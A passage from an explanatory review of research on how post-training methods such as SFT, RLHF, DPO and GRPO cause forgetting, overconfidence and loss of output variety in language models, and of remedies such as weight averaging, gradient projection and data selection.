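Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. Stronger models supplied the example answers for SFT in mathematics and chemistry. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

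Six tests measured the model's earlier skills, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and writing Python. Stronger training tends to improve the new skill more but also do more damage to earlier ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As the new skill improved, the earlier skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of earlier skills. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

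To find the cause of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier that they could retrain hundreds of times. The network had already learned to recognise clothing, which served as the old skill. They then trained it to respond to an even handwritten digit with any even digit, and to an odd one with any odd digit, so each image had five correct answers. In one SFT run, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. With reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct answers.

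In the small network, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent. These figures use a version of the divergence that averages over the original model's answers. The version in the RLHF penalty predicted forgetting in the small network nearly as well, explaining 93 percent of the variation.

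Shenfeld and colleagues use the name "RL's Razor" for the tendency of reinforcement learning to find a correct solution close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 percent of the time and two correct answers 30 and 20 percent of the time. In the ideal case, rewarding correctness removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in proportion, at 60 and 40 percent. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.69, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If the SFT examples always contain the less common correct answer, the model has to learn to give that answer every time, which raises the divergence to 1.61. The proof that reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution relies on conditions that a real network doesn't fully meet.

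When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the small network on correct labels as close as possible to its existing guesses, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The model forgot little with the two methods that trained it on its own current answers, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. It forgot more with the two that used a fixed set of answers from elsewhere.

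*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to training on the model's own answers, not to the KL penalty. In the paper's experiments, SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples before each pass through the data, but examples written only once at the start were not enough.

SimPO, one of the methods that used fixed answers, is related to DPO, so its poor result fits poorly with Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO did little damage. The results may differ because SimPO, unlike DPO, does not compare the model with a fixed reference.

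These experiments are only indirectly relevant to RLHF because they rewarded correctness, not human preference. A correctness reward stops changing the model once it answers every question correctly. A reward learned from preferences ranks good answers against each other, so it can keep changing the model long after its answers are acceptable. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so it should get some of the same protection against forgetting, but these results don't show how much.

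### The dispute over the cause

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on seven tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy on the tasks had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the original model scored 47.5, the SFT model 30.6 and the GRPO model 48.3. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may explain part of the gap. This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of best trade-offs.

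Lai and colleagues prefer the explanation that reinforcement learning updates the model selectively. In GRPO, a question produces no update if the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because their rewards are equal. SFT pulls the model towards the example answer every time, even on questions far beyond its ability. Lai and colleagues say their experiments motivate this account but don't prove it.

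Some of Lai and colleagues' results count against their explanation. They also tried ReMax, a reinforcement learning method that compares a sampled answer with the model's most likely one and also makes no update when the two rewards are equal. Yet the ReMax model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 12.1 points when the prompt asked for reasoning. It rose by one point when the prompt didn't, so at least some of the fall may be suppression. In another test, they removed questions that the model never answered correctly. On their account this should have done no harm, but forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points. However, removing the questions also cut the training data roughly in half, which may have contributed to the increase.

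The two explanations overlap. When a model trains on its own answers, a question causes no further change, on average, once all the model's answers to it are right.

The KL penalty matters little in either account, but removing it caused problems. Without it, Lai and colleagues' average accuracy on the seven tasks was nearly the same, at 59.5 percent against 60.0, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The resulting model was also more likely to report objects that weren't in a picture. On a test of this in which it reasoned before answering, its score fell from 86.6 to 74.2.

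Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found a clearer loss from reinforcement learning. They trained the same Qwen model, without a KL penalty, on visual reasoning problems with checkable answers. Its score for marking out objects in images fell from 65.1 to 57.6, dropping below the original model's after about 100 rounds of training. Its scores on seven of the other eight tests improved.

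Phan and colleagues restored the lost skill by mixing other tasks into the training and putting less emphasis on those the model had already mastered. The score for marking out objects rose to 67.2, and reasoning did not get worse. The added tasks included locating objects in pictures, so the model had practised something close to the tested skill. When they added a KL penalty to a run that already included the other tasks, the object score stayed at about 65 and the reasoning scores fell.

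### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) based the reward on human preferences in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public training data, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They also ran PPO and DPO.

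As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined. This model learned from its own answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues recommend, but still lost abilities. The reward is a likely reason, since picking the best of 32 answers in every round keeps pushing the policy further from where it started, even when most of the answers are good.

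Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the loss. The best was also one of the simplest, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

If RLHF moved a parameter from 0.020 to 0.030, averaging with an α of 0.2 gives 0.022. Averaging needs no further training, so developers can try many values of α on the same two models. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, which reduced the loss of abilities in their experiments without lowering the reward.

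For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and keeping the model's outputs close to the old ones. Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty in PPO. Mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, worked better than averaging for reading but worse for common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. That text was well under 1 percent of the model's original training data, and may have included too few examples of some abilities.

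Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their answers, so it isn't obvious why the method should work. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified classifier. Two models may rely on partly different features of the input, and the averaged model can use both sets, which are unlikely to fail at the same time. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar. They suggest that tasks have the most in common in a network's lower layers, which handle things like representing words. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on the ability tests improved.

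Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that divides the network into three blocks of layers, each with its own α, and keeps the mean of the three α values at a chosen level. It then searches for the combination that makes high-reward answers most probable. They tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are modest, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove the tax completely.

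### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Averaging repairs damage after training. Sun and colleagues try to prevent it at each step, using a method called orthogonal gradient projection. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. About 100 to 200 examples per set were enough.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions, leaving out any that nearly repeat another.
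4. Compute the gradient for the new safety data and subtract the part of it that lies along the protected directions.
5. Update the parameters with what remains, and recompute the protected directions every few steps.

In the two-parameter example, the ability to protect is French. The French gradient is (2, 1) and the preference gradient is (−2, 1). Their dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, and the dot product of the French gradient with itself is 5, so the part of the preference gradient that lies along the French one is −3/5 × (2, 1), or (−1.2, −0.6). Subtracting this part from the preference gradient leaves (−0.8, 1.6). A step of size 0.1 then changes the parameters by (0.08, −0.16). The French loss changes by 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, and the preference loss falls by 0.32 instead of 0.5.

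So the model still learns the preference, but more slowly. A real model has billions of parameters, and Sun and colleagues protected only two directions, so the subtraction usually leaves much more of the update intact. The subtraction also removes any part of the update that would have helped the protected ability.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with SFT and DPO using 10,000 safety examples, but not with reinforcement learning. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and then DPO. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 ordinary examples.

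| Test | Before | SFT and DPO | With averaging | With general data | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 97.1 |

Projection prevented almost all of the loss in instruction-following and kept the gain in safety. Averaging and general data lost a large part of that gain, so averaging does not always preserve the benefits of training as well as it did for OpenLLaMA. But the general-knowledge score was lower after projection than after ordinary training.

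The method protects only what its reference examples represent. In a run with DPO alone, the score on factual questions fell from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was only 1.9 when the protected direction was computed from examples of helpful answers, but 3.2 when it was computed from examples about truthfulness. The protected directions also go out of date as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues never recomputed them, the factual score was 1.5, no better than without the method. Projection also adds training time. SFT took just under three hours with it, compared with one hour and 49 minutes without it and just over four hours with general data.

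The same experiments included LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains small added matrices. After SFT and DPO with LoRA, the model scored 29.4 for following instructions, compared with 51.9 after training all the parameters. The LoRA model also had a perfect score for resisting harmful requests, so the training may have pushed it further towards refusing. Either way, freezing the original parameters did not protect the model's ability to follow instructions, because the added matrices still changed its answers.

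### Choosing or rewriting the training data

Developers can also limit the damage by changing what the model trains on. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* scores each preference pair for risk before DPO. A pair counts as risky if the model already strongly favours one of the two answers, if the answers differ greatly in length, or if the wording resembles material from general ability tests. Training then uses only the least risky 5 percent of pairs.

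For Llama 3.1 8B, training on all the harmlessness data lowered the average score on general tests by 5.4 points. Training on the selected pairs lowered it by 0.9 points and training on a random 5 percent lowered it by 1.1, so most of the benefit came from using less data. The selection mattered more for learning the preferences. Accuracy in telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs, 7.0 with random pairs and 8.7 with the full dataset.

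Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the choice of data affects forgetting. The researchers divided the pairs into five equal groups by how strongly the model already favoured one answer, and trained a separate model on each. General ability fell by 0.1 points in the model trained on the lowest-risk group and by 3.5 points in the one trained on the highest-risk group.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, rewrite the data instead. Before safety-training a model, they have it put the example thoughts and answers into its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task, they use the original text. They then train the model with ordinary SFT.

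They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiments. Before safety training, the smaller model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests. After training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of short fixed thoughts and refusals, it averaged 18.5 percent with the original text and 48.7 percent with the rewritten text. On two other safety datasets, rewriting raised the average from 40.7 to 44.1 percent and from 21.1 to 42.3 percent. With rewriting, the share of safe answers fell by about three points on DirectRefusal and hardly changed on the others.

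This fits the idea that a model forgets less when it trains on text it might have written itself. But DirectRefusal repeats one short thought in every example, and rewriting replaces it with many different ones, which could account for much of the improvement. Even with rewriting, the model lost 9 to 16 points on each dataset.

### How much of the third premise survives

Fine-tuning can change shared parameters without causing a substantial loss of ability. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one small network on the same images with different sets of correct labels, and the amount it forgot depended on which set they used. Sun and colleagues trained one model on the same safety data with and without projection. Its ability to follow instructions fell by 12 points without projection and by less than half a point with it. Any loss comes from the particular update, which developers can alter by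 changing the reward, the data or the method.

Chang could fairly reply that most of these remedies require developers to know which abilities they want to protect. Pretraining text, added tasks and reference gradients preserve the abilities they cover, and averaging preserves others to an unknown extent. If developers leave the generating model unchanged, training can't erase its abilities, so they don't need to list them.

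## Effects on calibration, variety and the prediction of human behaviour

Most of the tests so far mark one answer per question as right or wrong. But training can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers without changing which answer is most likely. Suppose a base model gives Canberra 60 percent and Sydney 35 percent as the capital of Australia, and RLHF moves the figures to 97 and 2. The model has become much more confident, but its score on an accuracy test stays the same.

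The probabilities matter to users who want to know how much to trust an answer, or who want ten different poems from one prompt. They also matter to researchers who use language models to predict how people will behave, because people don't all do the most likely thing.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

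Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 54 right, and answers another 40 with 50 percent confidence and gets 20 right. Its calibration error is zero. After further training, it gives the same 100 answers, all with 98 percent confidence. Its accuracy is still 74 percent, but its calibration error is 0.24, and a user can no longer tell which 40 answers to check. If training had instead moved the two confidence levels to 99 and 95 percent, the error would be almost as large, but a developer could correct it by converting 99 percent back to 90 and 95 percent back to 50. This rescaling works only if the model is still more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right.

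OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base model was highly calibrated on part of the general-knowledge test MMLU and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found the same problem in newer, smaller models. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and things. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the answer. The table counts an answer as confident if this mean was at least 95 percent.

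| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 4% | 23% |

The paper's headline figure is that post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35. This exaggerates the damage, because the base models were rarely confident and so had few confident errors to begin with. The shares in the last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, are a fairer comparison and still show serious overconfidence. Answers given with at least 95 percent confidence should be wrong at most one time in twenty, but in three of the post-trained models they were wrong about one time in four.

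To find out how much of this came from the chat format, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as their base versions. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18. Dropping the chat format therefore removed about half of the extra errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85 percent in Llama, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence. Training presumably taught the models to be so certain in that format, so it is still the cause, but the calibration that plain prompts restore was only suppressed.

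### Why rewards make a model overconfident

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on identical data, starting from Qwen3-4B, a small model that could already follow instructions. It found that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for 70 percent of them. SFT on the correct answers reaches its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the true rate. If the model instead gets one point for each correct answer, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", and this keeps rising until p is 1. A KL penalty stops p earlier, at a point that depends on β as well as the true rate. DPO can be more extreme: with β at 0.05, the value in this experiment, the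 best fit to a 70–30 split of preferences multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 20 million.

This doesn't make the rewarded model worse at answering. If it always says "yes", it is right 70 percent of the time, whereas a model that says "yes" at random on 70 percent of the questions is right only 58 percent of the time.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast between SFT and GRPO. Both raised accuracy, GRPO by more, but the GRPO models stayed overconfident while the SFT models were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. The paper also gives a reason why rewarding correct answers can't fix this overconfidence. When the researchers sampled many reasoned answers from the starting models, nearly all of them ended in a decision with a probability close to 1, whether or not it was right, so the reward had very few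 well-calibrated answers to reinforce. These high probabilities may partly result from how confidence was measured, because once a model has written out an argument for "yes", the word "yes" is almost certain to follow, however weak the argument.

SFT can also do harm. In one series of Llama checkpoints, Huang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the model's choice of first word, and that preference training then widened the gap between its most likely answer and the rest.

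Developers have had little reason to notice these effects. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that is only 20 percent sure scores higher on average by guessing.

### Ways to repair confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that instruction-tuned models stated when asked was better calibrated than their probabilities. So these models may still contain some information about what they don't know, even though their probabilities no longer show it. The same paper describes a method that uses the still-calibrated base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

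*The Alignment Paradox* tested five other fixes that leave the parameters unchanged, including cautious prompts and asking the model to check its own answer. When at most 3 percent of correct answers could be lost, none of the five removed more than about 8 percent of the confident errors. Self-checking also made the model abandon some correct answers.

Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that it stops widening the gap between two answers once the gap reaches a limit that depends on the model's uncertainty. In Mistral-7B, this removed 850 confident errors, or 35 percent of those made after ordinary DPO, but more than 1,500 remained.

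A more direct approach is to reward calibration itself. *CALIBER* (2026) has a model state its confidence before and after reasoning, and uses reinforcement learning to penalise the squared difference between that confidence and a target based on how often the model is right. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and states a confidence of q, its average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. In the paper's experiments, the method gave the best trade-off of those compared in a 7-billion-parameter model, and was among the best for calibration in a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to ruin calibration, though it does when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

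### Better summaries that resemble each other

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few experiments on RLHF proper, with a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. RLHF beat SFT on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had been fine-tuned on. In a second task, instruction following, RLHF's advantage was clearest on the test least like the training data, where each prompt contained several steps.

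The study measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post shared many more words and were much closer in meaning than after SFT. A third measure, which counts how often one summary contradicts or follows from another, showed no real difference. Ordinary summaries of one post shouldn't contradict each other, so the loss was in wording and emphasis more than in what the summaries claimed. Summaries of different posts also became less varied, but by a smaller amount. The reward model alone can't explain this smaller loss, because using the same model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries didn't cause it.

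For instruction-following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers.

Raising the KL penalty reduced both the quality of the summaries and their variety for each post, even though a stronger penalty should preserve variety. The researchers don't explain this result, which is a reason not to rely too much on the formulas that follow.

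### Why training settles on a few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost variety is what the standard objective asks for. "Mode collapse" means that a model keeps giving a few answers out of many good ones. Their argument starts from the ideal RLHF policy, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). For two answers a and b, this gives

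π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability. With β at 0.001, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than its rival becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to it. Answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio, so a good answer that was rare before training remains rare at any β. Keeping that ratio adds no variety, but it doesn't reduce variety further.

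To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. For example, three equally good answers might have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β set to 1, adding log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, to the second answer's reward and log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, to the third's makes all three equally likely in the ideal policy. In tests on language models and models that design molecules, this change increased variety without reducing quality.

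Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to how training reaches its result. During training, a model produces its common answers more often than its rare ones, so the common ones gain probability faster even when the reward is the same. The model in the earlier example was wrong half the time and gave two correct answers 30 and 20 percent of the time. Ideal training would raise these to 60 and 40 percent. Under the equation that Sinha and colleagues derive for training without a KL penalty, they instead reach about 82 and 17 percent by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent. Dividing each reward by how often the model gives that answer cancels the effect.

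The two explanations are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training with a penalty would end, while Sinha and colleagues describe how training drifts when nothing corrects the drift.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human preferences may narrow a model further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters like typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both well above zero.

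To see what this does, write the reward as true quality plus the bias, r_true + α · log π_ref, and put it into the formula for the ideal policy:

π* ∝ π_ref · exp((r_true + α · log π_ref)/β) = π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The bias raises each reference probability to a power greater than 1, which favours outputs that were already common. If three jokes are equally good and α/β is 1, the power is 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, or about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after dividing by their sum. Lowering β brings the first joke's probability close to 1.

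The estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Their data are good evidence that the bias exists but don't show how much variety it removes.

### How much variety prompting restores

The proposed remedy changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. A model that is repeatedly asked to name an American state may keep answering California or Texas. But when asked for a list of states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

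Zhang and colleagues tested this at each training stage of Tülu 3 70B by having the model continue poems and scoring how much the results differed from each other. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With a direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed around 30 percent at every stage. After DPO, the model therefore showed 67 percent of the base model's variety with the new prompt, compared with 24 percent with the direct prompt.

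Most of the loss that prompting could recover was therefore suppression. SFT accounted for about 25 of the 35 points lost under direct prompting, so preference training contributed less to the loss than the theory would suggest.

The gain in variety may not come from asking for probabilities. In the paper's own human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, the variety of jokes rose from 1.83 with direct prompting to 2.93 when the model listed five jokes, and to 3.01 when it added probabilities. The probabilities helped more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers within 100 tries with the plain request and 87.2 percent with the same prompt plus probabilities. This doesn't weaken the case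 that answers are suppressed, because the plain request also gets the model to produce answers it would otherwise not give.

Post-training does not always make a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are more varied than the target on some datasets, and that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

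### Costs of narrower answers

A narrower model can fail at hard problems that its earlier version would have solved given enough attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent, that falls to 23 percent, although the change would be hard to detect in a single-attempt test. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers success over many attempts. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), such training improved a Tülu model's results on competition mathematics with 16 attempts but worsened them with 256. The rewards in these studies came from checking answers,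 so the results don't show how large the effect is when models are trained on human preferences.

Uniform answers also make mistakes harder to catch. A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA from a post-trained model. On 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers were essentially the same. For those questions, checking for agreement can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one.

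In a smaller comparison, Qwen3-14B gave ten matching answers to 1.0 percent of questions as a base model and 28.5 percent after post-training. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral-7B, the figure was 0 percent for the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. For Tülu 3, which was trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it was only 0.5 percent.

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT doesn't. A rise from 1.5 to 4.0 percent is weak evidence for this, especially since Tülu 3 also had DPO and barely changed. The poem results also count against it, because SFT caused most of the loss of variety there. But the two studies measure different things, since Liu counts only questions on which variety disappears entirely. The results also depend heavily on how one decides that two answers match. Liu's 40 percent comes from comparing wording,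 and comparing meaning gives 79 percent.

Some of the uncertainty remains in the token probabilities within each answer. After DPO, Zephyr's average uncertainty about the next token was 66 percent of the base model's. On questions where all ten answers matched, this token-level uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. It separated them better on school mathematics, where one model's accuracy was 84.4 percent overall and 93.2 percent on the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty.

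### Predicting what people will do

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well language models predict human behaviour, an ability that ordinary benchmarks leave out. Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants, nearly always in their post-trained versions. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models from 23 model families with "aligned" versions from the same developers. They counted a model as aligned if it had any training beyond text prediction, typically SFT followed by RLHF or DPO.

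The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to trust the seller.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
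- In the matrix games, two players choose at the same time between two options, ten times over. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play, then recorded the probability it gave each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject". A model won a comparison if its probabilities correlated better with what people did. The researchers left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted decisions, or in which both predicted poorly. They then repeated the comparison on single decisions, using 2,416 matrix games played once and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

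| Setting | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. Aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 on the one-shot games, where they led on all 12 types of game in the set, and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. The same reversal occurred within individual games. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history to interpret, aligned models won 61 to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

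Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage, though it seems to affect its size somewhat. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and aligned models received their usual chat format, and base models won by 9.7 to 1. They still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never trained on. The researchers also tried ten wordings in the bargaining and negotiation games, such as asking the model to predict what a human would do or to play a selfish person. Across these wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

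The counts overstate the independent evidence, because 82 of the 213 wins came from Qwen models and the same pair could contribute wins from several games. But none of the 23 families showed a consistent advantage for aligned models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern as a "normative bias". Raters reward answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible, so an aligned model predicts that people will behave that way. In one-shot games people often do, and their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. The aligned models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than the base models'. Over several rounds, people bluff, hold grudges and punish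 each other, which raters would be less likely to approve of in a chatbot.

The human players in this experiment faced language models, usually without knowing it, so their behaviour may differ from play between people. The experiment also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. Part of the base models' advantage may come from the calibration problem described above, because a model that ranked every decision correctly but pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1 could have a lower correlation than a calibrated one.

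### Damage or a change of purpose

One can read all three effects as a change in what the model's probabilities are for. A base model's probabilities estimate what text would come next. After RLHF, they determine which answer the model gives, and a model that has a best answer should usually give it. For example, someone who asks for the capital of Australia is better served by "Canberra" every time than by "Sydney" 35 percent of the time, even if that percentage is well calibrated. Shapira and colleagues defend this reading with their own results. They argue that catastrophic forgetting would have made aligned models worse everywhere, but aligned models outperformed base models on one-shot games and lotteries.

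The other reading is that users have lost something useful. A doctor deciding which of a model's answers to check needs confidence that tracks accuracy, even if the model's probabilities now serve another purpose. The argument from one-shot games rules out a general decline, but training could still have damaged one particular skill, such as using a long history of play to predict an opponent, without affecting others.

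The first reading is mostly right about variety, since a different prompt brings back much of what is missing. It is only partly right about calibration. Using plain prompts or asking the model to state its confidence recovers some calibration, but post-trained models also give some wrong answers with the same certainty as right ones, and rescaling the confidence scores cannot separate the two.

The decline in predicting human behaviour is the hardest of these effects to explain as a change of purpose rather than a loss of ability. Explicitly asking the aligned models to predict a human didn't close the gap, which is some evidence of forgetting. A stronger test would be to retrain an aligned model briefly on some of the games and see whether its predictions recover on the others, but nobody has run it yet.

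These effects show that preference training can weaken a model's abilities in ways that exam scores don't measure, but they are not the loss of "key knowledge parameters" that Chang describes. Developers who need these abilities can keep the base model and use it alongside the trained one. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating people over several rounds, which doesn't require changing where ethical judgement takes place.

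## When raters approve of wrong answers

Raters' preference for familiar text makes a model's answers more alike. Raters can also be wrong about the facts, and then the reward favours wrong answers. This is the most direct way for human feedback to make a model less competent, and it can happen without disagreement over values or accidental damage to shared parameters.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

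Suppose 101 raters each pick the correct one of two answers 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 98 percent of the time, which is the usual argument for pooling.

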